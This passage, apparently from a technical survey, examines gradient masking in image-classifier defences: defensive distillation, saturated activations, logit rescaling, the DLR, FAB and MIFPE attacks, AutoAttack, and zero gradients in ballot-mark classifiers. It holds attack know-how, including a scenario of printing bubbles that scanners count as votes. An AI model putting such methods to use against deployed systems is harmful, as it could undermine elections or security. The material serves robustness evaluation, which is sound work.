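The change also helps on ordinary networks. Two of the seven losses differed only in whether they compared softmax probabilities or logits. On an undistilled MNIST network with randomly chosen targets, the logit version succeeded on every image, while the probability version succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within the valid range.

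Against networks distilled at T = 100, the logit-difference attack again succeeded every time, on both datasets and under three measures of distance. The more informative comparison is how much it had to change the images. These are averages for randomly chosen targets, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
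|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Overall (Euclidean) length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner call the benefit of distillation marginal. That description fits their MNIST results better than their CIFAR-10 results, where two of the three distances grew by about 80%. Even so, the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.023 is about 6 levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, less than the 8 that Mądry and colleagues allowed when they tested their adversarially trained network.

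In MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, JSMA's success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as in the original work. The average distance to the adversarial examples that the new attack found was practically uncorrelated with temperature (a correlation of −0.05).

A second way past the defence used no gradient from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary network with κ set high, so that it got the resulting images wrong by a wide margin, and many of these images also fooled the distilled network.

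Distillation still blocked FGSM when the attack used logits divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they didn't know why. FGSM was a weak attack in their tests. On an ordinary MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen target for only 42% of images, even when they searched for the best ε.

### Saturated hidden layers

In 2017 Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed a biologically inspired defence that also relied on saturation. During training, they added a penalty that pushed the activations inside the network to the flat parts of their response curves. A sigmoid unit's curve is flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained two small networks with this penalty and attacked them with FGSM. One network used sigmoid units and the other ReLUs, which output zero for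 any negative input.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Under standard FGSM | Under FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the input derivatives were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every derivative was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

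Brendel and Bethge stabilised the gradient in two ways. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer's activations, much as Carlini and Wagner had divided the logits. In the sigmoid network, they reduced the steepness (the "gain") of the hidden units while computing the gradient. Unlike dividing the logits, this changes the network's function, so an image that fools the modified network might not fool the original. They therefore tested every altered image on the original saturated network, and the last column of the table gives those results.

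Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and couldn't be certain that their own networks matched the originals. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the reported robustness was more than a numerical effect.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

A month later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade their defence, both because it masked gradients and because adversarial examples built on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one. Their revised method kept the temperature at 1 throughout and trained the second network to assign inputs to an extra "outlier" class if the first network was uncertain about them. On MNIST, adversarial examples built on substitute networks did about as well as direct attacks, which suggested that the gradients were no longer masked. Accuracy on clean images fell from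 98.41% to 97.28%, and an optimisation attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel described the evaluation as preliminary.

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argued that breaking the original defence never required a sophisticated attack. Saturation removes only the gradient of the loss for the true class, which standard FGSM uses. A targeted version of FGSM lowers the loss for a wrong class t, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the target logit, p_t − 1, stays close to −1. In their experiments, this attack fooled networks distilled at T = 30.

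This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who found zero gradients for targeted cross-entropy attacks as well. The difference probably comes from the order of the calculations. A program that computes p_t first may store it as zero, which makes the derivative of the logarithm come out as zero or undefined. A program that computes the loss directly from the logits keeps the −1.

Katzir and Elovici also trained a single network without soft labels, using the ordinary labels at high temperature and then setting the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was as accurate and as resistant to attack as a distilled network. The apparent protection therefore came from the change in temperature, and the soft labels contributed nothing measurable.

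Katzir and Elovici concluded more broadly from the −1 that a network that blocks targeted attacks must lose its ability to learn, because a targeted attack uses the same gradient that would train the network to accept a wrong label. But a network's owner can train it first and remove the gradient afterwards, and they suggested looking for ways to do that.

### The 2022 proposal

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, set out to remove the gradient for targeted attacks too. They pass each logit through a sigmoid or a tanh (a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1) before softmax. During training they first divide the logit by a temperature of 20 for MNIST or 50 for CIFAR-10, and they remove this division afterwards. The function's inputs are then so large in magnitude that its outputs are close to their limits,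 where the slope is practically zero. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope, so almost none of it reaches the image, whichever class the attacker targets.

The CIFAR-10 results include a distilled network for comparison. BIM is PGD without the random start, and DeepFool is an untargeted attack that moves towards the nearest decision boundary. The first three attacks could change each colour value by up to 6 levels out of 255, and the last two had a limit on the overall length of the change.

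| Attack success rate | Ordinary | Distilled | With sigmoid | With tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.58% | 13.85% | 4.04% | 1.70% |
| BIM | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
| BIM, targeted | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 3.08% | 1.75% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 100% | 2.17% | 0.89% |

The distilled column supports Katzir and Elovici's account of targeted attacks. But their description of distillation as highly effective against untargeted attacks is too broad, because DeepFool is untargeted and succeeded every time in that column.

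The Carlini–Wagner attack fails in the last two columns because Tuna and colleagues assumed an attacker who uses the model "as it is". The attack therefore compared the scores that come out of the sigmoid or tanh, which are saturated, so the gradient of their difference vanishes. An attacker with full access can use the scores before that function instead. Sigmoid and tanh always rise, so the same class has the highest score before and after the function. Removing the function therefore doesn't change the predicted labels, and it restores the gradient of an ordinary network. Restoring the division by the training temperature should work too.

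Tuna and colleagues report neither attack. They also didn't run Square Attack, which needs no gradient and which they describe in their literature review as able to break defences that mask gradients. FGSM's success against the sigmoid network fell from 4.07% to 4.04% when they doubled the permitted change from 3 to 6 levels, which is also a warning sign.

No later evaluation of this defence appears to exist, so the case against it rests on the argument above and on what happened to the earlier saturated networks. An evaluator could not detect the problem from the sigmoid network's confidence, which cannot exceed 0.232 with ten classes because softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1.

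### Does an obstacle count as a defence?

The best argument for these defences is that attackers have limited time and skill. Someone who runs a standard attack on a distilled network will see it fail and may move on, and the defender has spent very little effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tested whether AI agents could break published defences without help, offers some evidence that obstacles matter. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51. When a defence had a gradient that was no use for finding an attack, the agents never found the right fix. However, those agents used models from early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

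Standard tools can miss masked gradients even when experts run them. Boytsov (2025) built a randomised combination of CIFAR-10 classifiers that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, but 18.2% under an attack designed for that defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks, and gives a saturated softmax as its example.

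Step 4 doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example stays at the same distance from the original image. The attacker needs one extra division, which somebody has to discover only once, and an attacker who builds examples on a substitute network doesn't need it. A defender could still argue that delaying attackers has some value, but robust accuracy doesn't measure delay. Neither Papernot and colleagues nor Tuna and colleagues measured how much effort an attacker who knew how their defences worked would need to defeat them.

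## One image classifier attacked at different logit scales

A network can be saturated without anyone changing a temperature. Croce and Hein found an example in a CIFAR-10 defence that Matan Atzmon and colleagues released in 2019. Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each of the four versions with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The attack could change each colour value by at most about 8 levels out of 255.

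Dividing the logits changes only the temperature, so all four versions classify every input identically and have the same true robust accuracy. If PGD gives different values for them, the difference is an error in the attack, and the lowest value is closest to the true one.

With the original logits, almost every entry of the input gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits, with no other change to the attack, produced a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

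Croce and Hein also attacked the original network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, where it labels 81.30% of images correctly. They ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next), and with five starts per variant. All six variants left an accuracy of exactly 78.94%, since the step size can't matter if there is no gradient to follow. On TRADES, an adversarially trained network with small logit gaps, the six results ranged from 55.21% to 56.24%.

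AutoAttack reduced the saturated network's accuracy to 40.22%, so the true attack success rate is at least 51%, compared with the 3% measured using PGD. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% robust accuracy, so they evidently didn't rely on PGD with the undivided logits. Doing so would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by 39 points.

The thresholds for 32-bit arithmetic explain why the divisor has to be so large. This is the defence in which Yu and Xu found logit gaps in the thousands. With the limits of 16.6 for the true-class term and about 103 for the whole gradient, two illustrative gaps give these results:

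| Divisor | Original gap of 500 | Original gap of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500: gradient zero | 5,000: gradient zero |
| 10 | 50: true-class term missing | 500: gradient zero |
| 100 | 5: gradient correct | 50: true-class term missing |
| 1,000 | 0.5: gradient correct | 5: gradient correct |

A larger divisor isn't always better, though. As it grows, the softmax probabilities become nearly equal, and the cross-entropy gradient gives every wrong class nearly the same weight. In a ten-class problem, the wrong class with the highest logit then gets only about a ninth of that weight, and the rest goes to classes that the attack may be unable to make the top prediction. A single divisor for all images is a compromise between those with large logit gaps and those with small ones.

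### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein looked for a loss that needs no divisor. Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change a classifier's decisions, so they wanted a loss that stays the same under both operations. Cross-entropy stays the same only when a constant is added. The same is true of the logit-difference loss that Carlini and Wagner used against distillation, which in its untargeted form is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit.

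Dividing by a second difference between logits removes the scale, since both differences grow by the same factor. Croce and Hein chose the largest logit minus the third largest, and called the result the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the panda photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −(4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = −0.667. It lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong. Shifting or scaling the three logits has these effects:

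| Logits | Cross-entropy (32-bit) | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.667 |
| 54, 52, 51 (50 added) | 0.17 | −2 | −0.667 |
| 400, 200, 100 (multiplied by 100) | 0 | −200 | −0.667 |
| 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 (divided by 100) | 1.08 | −0.02 | −0.667 |

DLR needs at least three classes. With two, there is no third logit, and using the second in its place would give −(z_y − z_other) / (z_y − z_other) = −1 for every correctly classified input, so the gradient would be zero. Any other loss that is unchanged by shifting and scaling the logits would have the same problem. Shifting and scaling can turn the two logits of any correctly classified input into 1 for the true class and 0 for the other, so such a loss must have the same value for all of these inputs.

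The denominator also changes what the attack tries to do. These are the derivatives of each loss with respect to the three logits in the panda example:

| Loss | Panda (true) | Bear | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.156 | +0.114 | +0.042 |
| Logit difference | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.111 | +0.333 | −0.222 |

An attack using DLR tries to lower the raccoon logit, which does not help "bear" overtake "panda". Croce and Hein wanted the loss to favour images where the top two logits are close together and clearly above the third. This may help the attack on some networks and hinder it on others.

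### Averages over 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 published networks, limiting the largest change to any pixel. They ran ordinary PGD and their own variant, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and first checks its progress after 22% of its planned steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

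| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Much of the difference between cross-entropy and the other losses comes from two networks. With Auto-PGD, switching from cross-entropy to the logit difference lowers robust accuracy from 79% to 40% on the saturated network and from 86% to almost zero on a 2020 CIFAR-10 network. These two networks account for about 2.9 of the 4.5 points between the two averages. Cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where Auto-PGD lowers robust accuracy to 44.6% with cross-entropy and to about 46% with either alternative.

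Croce and Hein prefer DLR to the logit difference because its failures are less severe. On individual networks, robust accuracy under the logit difference was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, but never more than 5 points lower. When the limit was on the overall length of the change to the image, the choice of loss made little difference.

The saturated network is one on which DLR did worse than the logit difference. With DLR, PGD without momentum left 57.45% accuracy at the smallest step size and 44.62% at the largest, whereas with the logit difference it left between 40.28% and 42.30% over the same step sizes. DLR therefore restored a gradient, but the logit difference gave a more effective one. PGD uses only the signs of the derivatives, so the logit difference's dependence on scale doesn't weaken the attack at these scales. Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could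 "in principle" mask the logit difference's gradient.

### Why FAB ignores the scale

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, avoids the problem without a special loss. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and so it needs to know how far away the decision boundary is. It treats the logits as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary between the true class y and another class i as

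distance = |zᵢ − z_y| / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇z_y‖

If distance is measured as the largest change to any pixel, the denominator is the sum of the absolute derivatives. FAB moves towards the nearest class boundary, with a pull back towards the original image. Whenever it finds a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, and adding a constant to all the logits changes neither. In the earlier two-pixel example, the logits differ by s and the derivatives of their difference are −3s and s. The estimated distance is s / 4s = 0.25 for every s, and changing each pixel by 0.25 reaches the boundary exactly. PGD on cross-entropy failed in this example at s = 20 and s = 110.

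FAB also works with two classes, because it uses the ratio as a distance and never differentiates it. But FAB still needs informative derivatives of the logits. On one network whose output jumps as the input changes, a version of FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which searches at random, lowered accuracy from 79% to 20%.

### Near-zero loss in ordinary networks

Gaps in the thousands are rare, but gaps around 17 or 18 aren't, and they are enough to remove the true-class term while leaving a nonzero gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, looked for such failures in networks that nobody had designed as defences. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network without any penalty on large weights, attacked it with FGSM at 8 levels out of 255, and compared the images on which the attack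 succeeded with those on which it failed:

| Average | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 7.20 | 18.73 |
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |

With ten classes, the true-class term disappears at a gap of 16.6 to 18.8, so many of the surviving images were probably in the range where FGSM moves some pixels the wrong way. But the average gap of 18.73 corresponds to a loss below 10⁻⁷, so the average loss of 0.0011 must come from a minority of images with much smaller gaps, on which FGSM failed for some other reason.

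Lee and Chandrakasan also built adversarial examples on a substitute network and tested them on this one. Accuracy fell to 13.22%, compared with 14.04% under direct attack. The difference is small, but a direct attack should normally reduce accuracy more than a transferred one.

They tried two repairs: dividing the logits by a constant, and lowering the loss for the second most likely class instead of raising it for the true class. The table shows accuracy under attacks limited to 4 levels out of 255.

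| Loss | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original cross-entropy | 19.50% | 2.55% |
| Logits divided by 10 | 13.77% | 2.06% |
| Logits divided by 50 | 15.24% | 2.26% |
| Logits divided by 100 | 15.38% | 2.26% |
| Second most likely class as target | 10.79% | 1.68% |

(Lee and Chandrakasan ran the repaired attacks only on images that had survived the original attack. FGSM therefore got a second attempt, which accounts for some of its improvement. They gave the original PGD extra random starts to make up for this.)

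Dividing the logits by 100 worked less well than dividing them by 10, probably because it spreads the weight more evenly across the wrong classes. Numerical error can't explain the difference, since both divisors bring a gap of 18.73 well within the safe range. Targeting the runner-up class worked best. On a saturated image, this is nearly the same as using the logit difference, because the attack raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's logit with almost equal weight.

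The same failure appeared in all eight ordinary networks tested on three datasets. Targeting the runner-up lowered accuracy under FGSM by between 1 and 19 points. It changed accuracy under PGD by at most about 6 points, and the change was negligible on several networks because they already misclassified almost every image under PGD. A penalty on large weights roughly halved the effect on FGSM in the small network, from 8.7 points to 4.5.

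Even a modest error can reverse a comparison between networks. Lee and Chandrakasan compared a narrow network with one 16 times as wide, and the wide one seemed 10.14 points more robust under L2-bounded PGD. After they corrected for saturation and for kinks in the network's response, the advantage shrank to 0.41 points. In another experiment, they removed 92.5% of a large network's weights in stages. Robust accuracy seemed to fall by more than 25 points under standard PGD, but by less than 1 point under the corrected attack. The full network had looked more robust mostly because it was more saturated.

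### Dividing by the logit gap

Yu and Xu's remedy is to choose a new divisor for every image at every step. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is cross-entropy computed from rescaled logits:

MIFPE(x, y) = CE(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

Δ is the current logit gap, so the rescaled gap is always T. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, in a two-class network, the rescaled gap would never change and its derivative would be zero, as with DLR. With Δ held constant, the gradient in the two-pixel example is (−0.81, +0.27) for every value of s, and both signs are correct.

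For the panda photograph, the gap is 2, so the first step uses the probabilities that a temperature of 2 would give. Yu and Xu chose T = 1 because the relative error of the gradient was smallest near that value in a two-class calculation with 16-bit numbers.

They then ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on a range of published networks. The table gives robust accuracy for the saturated network and two adversarially trained ones, TRADES and YOPO. The last row gives the lowest robust accuracy known at the time, from a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

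| Loss | Saturated network | TRADES | YOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% | 55.21% | 46.05% |
| Logit difference | 40.07% | 53.94% | 47.02% |
| DLR | 45.10% | 54.11% | 47.55% |
| MIFPE | 40.06% | 53.22% | 45.19% |
| Lowest known | 39.77% | 53.08% | 44.83% |

On the saturated network, measured robust accuracy is 39 points lower with MIFPE than with cross-entropy, but the older logit-difference loss does just as well. MIFPE has a clearer advantage on the other two networks, where it beats every other loss in the table by 0.7 to 2.4 points. The comparison also includes GAMA, an attack by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues that adds a term based on the network's output for the original image. GAMA comes close to MIFPE on TRADES and YOPO but leaves robust accuracy at 79.69% on the saturated network.

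Yu and Xu's own results make it hard to accept their explanation that the gains on unsaturated networks come from smaller rounding errors. When they ran PGD with the rescaled gap fixed at various values of T, the attack became weaker as T fell towards zero, whether they used 16-bit, 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are more than 500 million times smaller in 64-bit numbers than in 32-bit numbers, so if they had caused the weakness, it should have disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic.

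A likelier explanation is that MIFPE changes how much weight the attack puts on each wrong class. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, where "raccoon" has the lowest, cross-entropy gives "raccoon" 27% of the total weight on wrong classes and MIFPE gives it 38%. If the attack then brings the logits to 4, 3.9 and 3, cross-entropy still gives "raccoon" 29%, but MIFPE gives it only 0.01%, because dividing the logits by the 0.1 gap between the top two magnifies their differences tenfold. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight over several wrong classes when the attack is far from the boundary and concentrates it on the closest one as the attack approaches.

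This fits another observation by Yu and Xu. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, cross-entropy quickly brought the true logit almost level with the highest other logit and then got stuck, while MIFPE continued across the decision boundary. Yu and Xu take the stall as a sign of growing rounding error, but an attack that keeps directing a large part of its effort at "raccoon" could get stuck in the same way.

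They also argue that the logit difference and DLR losses are weaker because they discard most of the logits. The YOPO column supports this, since plain cross-entropy beats both losses there. Their direct test is less convincing. They excluded the weaker classes by multiplying the logits until those classes' probabilities underflowed to zero, so the attacks that used fewer classes also used more extreme logits.

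A drawback of MIFPE is that its value no longer measures the attack's progress. For a two-class network, it equals 0.313 at every correctly classified image, however close the image is to the boundary. An attack such as Auto-PGD, which compares loss values to set its step size, would need another measure, such as the logit gap. On MNIST, MIFPE also remained up to about 4 points above the lowest known results, so a good loss didn't make up for the limits of a single gradient attack.

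### The 2025 error analysis

Yu and colleagues set out to replace the empirical choice of T = 1 with a derived one. For an image that the classifier still gets right, they bound the relative error of the important part of the gradient by

error ≤ e_max / |c · (1 − p_y) · ∇(z_(2) − z_y)|, with c = t / Δ

Here z_(2) is the runner-up's logit, p_y is the true class's probability after rescaling, and e_max is the largest rounding error, which they set at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. The derivatives of the logits don't depend on t, so the bound is smallest where c · (1 − p_y) is largest. Setting its derivative to zero gives

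t* = Δ · B · (B − 1) / (−S)

B is the sum of exp(c(zⱼ − z_y)) over the classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by zⱼ − z_y. Both depend on t through c, so the equation has to be solved numerically. For two classes it reduces to t = 1 + e^−t, and the solution is 1.28. For the panda logits, t* is 1.23. The best factor depends only on the logits, not on the number format, and it isn't far from the value of 1 that Yu and Xu found by experiment. Yu and colleagues recompute it before every step and use a different rule once the attack has succeeded.

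The derivation assumes that the rounding error stays the same when c shrinks the gradient. But floating-point rounding errors are roughly proportional to the numbers themselves, so multiplying by a small c leaves the relative error almost unchanged. For two classes, moving from t = 1 to t = 1.28 also lowers the bound by only about 3%. The rounding error is already a few parts in ten million, so a reduction of that size could hardly change the sign of a derivative.

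The measured gains are accordingly small, and Yu and colleagues call them modest. Replacing 1 with t* lowered the saturated network's robust accuracy from 40.15% to 40.12% and did not change the results for TRADES (53.27%) or YOPO (45.08%). The largest improvement on any CIFAR-10 network was 0.19 points. On both networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, t* did slightly worse than 1. Yu and colleagues also analysed targeted attacks but tested only untargeted ones.

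### The losses in current use

Yu and colleagues described AutoAttack as the de facto standard for measuring robustness in July 2025. It contains neither version of MIFPE. Croce and Hein assembled it from four attacks and count an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes
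- a targeted version of FAB, also with 100 steps for each of nine target classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

The targeted DLR loss replaces the largest wrong logit in the numerator with the target class's logit, and the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest. If the denominator used only the third-largest logit and the target class had that logit, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image.

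The attacks that make up AutoAttack fail on different networks. The last column below shows how many points each attack's robust accuracy was above the best attack's, on the tested network where this gap was largest.

| Attack | Saturated network | Worst shortfall on any network |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 40.73% | 59 points |
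| Square Attack | 47.99% | 70 points |
| All four combined | 40.22% | – |

Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy despite its failures, partly because it did best against randomized classifiers, which can give the same image a different label each time. An attack on such a classifier should make the true class's probability as low as possible, and maximizing cross-entropy does this directly.

Targeted DLR, the most dependable of the four, needs at least four logits, so it can't be used on a two-class classifier. Cross-entropy runs with two classes but can still return a zero gradient.

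## Ballot-mark classifiers with exactly zero gradients

Mahmood and colleagues encountered this zero gradient in classifiers that were not designed as defences. A ballot scanner cuts out a small image of each bubble a voter can fill in, and the classifier decides whether the bubble is blank or marked.

Mahmood and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a ballot printer and prints bubbles that look empty but count as votes. White-box attacks are realistic here because US voting system guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. As far as the researchers know, no real voting machine uses any of the models they tested.

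Each image is 40 × 50 pixels. The smaller of their two greyscale datasets contains 35,429 blank and 7,250 filled bubbles. The larger one adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial marks that lie close to the border between blank and marked. They trained six models on each dataset:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which has one weight per pixel and 2,001 parameters in all
- three convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image: SimpleCNN (about 29,000 parameters), ResNet-20 (568,000) and VGG-16 (14.7 million)
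- two vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another: CaiT and Twins (about 57 million each)

Blank and filled bubbles are easy to tell apart. Every model labelled more than 99.9% of them correctly, except the SVM trained on the larger dataset, which got 91.7% right.

### Zero gradients at the first step

Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss against three of the models, changing each pixel by at most about 8 levels out of 255. For each model, they took 500 marks and 500 blanks that the model classified correctly and counted how many had an input gradient of exactly zero at every pixel on the first step.

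| Model | Training set | Test images | Zero gradients (of 500) | Average probability of "marked" | Average probability of "blank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Smaller | Marks | 0 | 0.9939 | 0.0061 |
| SVM | Smaller | Blanks | 0 | 0.1274 | 0.8737 |
| SimpleCNN | Smaller | Marks | 500 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SimpleCNN | Smaller | Blanks | 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.0 |
| ResNet-20 | Smaller | Marks | 500 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
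| ResNet-20 | Smaller | Blanks | 500 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SVM | Larger | Marks | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| SVM | Larger | Blanks | 0 | 0.0977 | 0.1466 |
| SimpleCNN | Larger | Marks | 498 | 1.0 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| SimpleCNN | Larger | Blanks | 0 | 0.0 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-20 | Larger | Marks | 23 | 0.2847 | 0.0036 |
| ResNet-20 | Larger | Blanks | 156 | 0.0020 | 0.4903 |

Four of the average probability pairs for the larger dataset add up to much less than 1. They must contain some error, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 for every image and so their averages must too. The counts of zero gradients don't depend on these pairs.

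SimpleCNN's results on the smaller dataset show that a confidence of 1.0 doesn't reveal whether the gradient is zero. Its average confidence was 1.0 for marks and for blanks, but only the marks had zero gradients. For the blanks, the average probability of the wrong class corresponds to a logit gap of about 48. At that gap, only the true-class term has disappeared. (The least confident images dominate such an average, so many of the gaps were probably larger.)

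Mahmood and colleagues don't explain why the networks became so confident. The easy task probably contributed, since logits can keep growing after a network classifies every training example correctly. The training settings may have contributed too. SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 had no penalty on large weights, and ResNet-20 was trained on the smaller dataset using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so this rate lets weights grow quickly. On the larger dataset, where the rate was 0.0005, ResNet-20 had zero gradients on 179 of the 1,000 bubbles, compared with all of them on the smaller dataset.

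### Two images worked by hand

To find out why some gradients were zero, Mahmood and colleagues compared two similar-looking swatches that both count as marks. ResNet-20's gradient was zero for the first and nonzero for the second. The table shows each step of the softmax calculation for both swatches, with the value for "marked" first in each pair.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
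| Logits | 49.218, −48.582 | 18.516, −18.059 |
| Logit gap | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Exponentials | 2.37 × 10²¹, 7.96 × 10⁻²² | 1.10 × 10⁸, 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Exact probability of "blank" | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Exact derivatives at the logits | −3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, +3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | −1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, +1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit derivatives, subnormals kept | 0, +3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0, +1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit derivatives, subnormals flushed | 0, 0 | 0, +1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

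In the first image, the probability of "marked" rounds to 1, which removes the true-class term. Mahmood and colleagues also set the probability of "blank" to zero because they say that dividing such a small number by such a large one underflows. But the quotient, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, is a subnormal number about 240 times the smallest positive value that the 32-bit format can hold. It becomes exactly zero only if the system flushes subnormals or a later step, such as averaging the loss over 1,000 images, shrinks it further.

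For the second image, they give the probability of "marked" as 0.9999999. In 32-bit arithmetic it is exactly 1, because the gap is more than twice the limit of 16.6. 64-bit arithmetic has a limit of 36.7 and returns a value just below 1, so they probably used 64-bit numbers when they checked by hand. In the 32-bit network, the true-class term of the second image's gradient is already zero, and the gradient is nonzero only because of the term for "blank".

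Losing that term probably did little harm here. The two logits are nearly equal and opposite in both images, which suggests that raising one lowers the other by about the same amount, so the gradient would keep its signs. For the SVM the two changes are exactly equal and opposite, because Mahmood and colleagues gave it a second output equal to 1 minus the first.

The fix by Barron and colleagues would restore the second image's true-class term, but it would help with the first image only on a system that keeps subnormal numbers.

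Mahmood and colleagues also suspect TensorFloat-32, a shortened number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on NVIDIA hardware. It has fewer significant digits than the ordinary 32-bit format but the same range, so it doesn't underflow any sooner. Rounding a logit of 49 to TensorFloat-32 precision changes it by less than 0.02, which would matter only for a logit gap already at the limit. They didn't test 64-bit numbers, which could easily represent the first image's derivative if the whole network used them.

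### Cross-entropy against the two-class logit loss

The denominator of DLR needs a third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped it and kept the numerator:

L(x, y) = −(z_y − z_other) = z_other − z_y

This is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's logit difference, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the gap grows.

They then ran Auto-PGD with both losses on 500 marks and 500 blanks for each model. The SVM's results were identical under the two losses, as expected from its mirrored outputs. For CaiT and Twins, the two losses gave robust accuracies within about 2 points of each other, except for Twins trained on the larger dataset, which had 24.3% under cross-entropy and 1.1% under the logit loss at the smallest limit. The other large differences were in the convolutional networks. The columns give the largest permitted change to a pixel, in levels out of 255, and the entries are robust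 accuracies.

| Network, training set | Loss | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, smaller | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| | Logit loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, larger | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Logit loss | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
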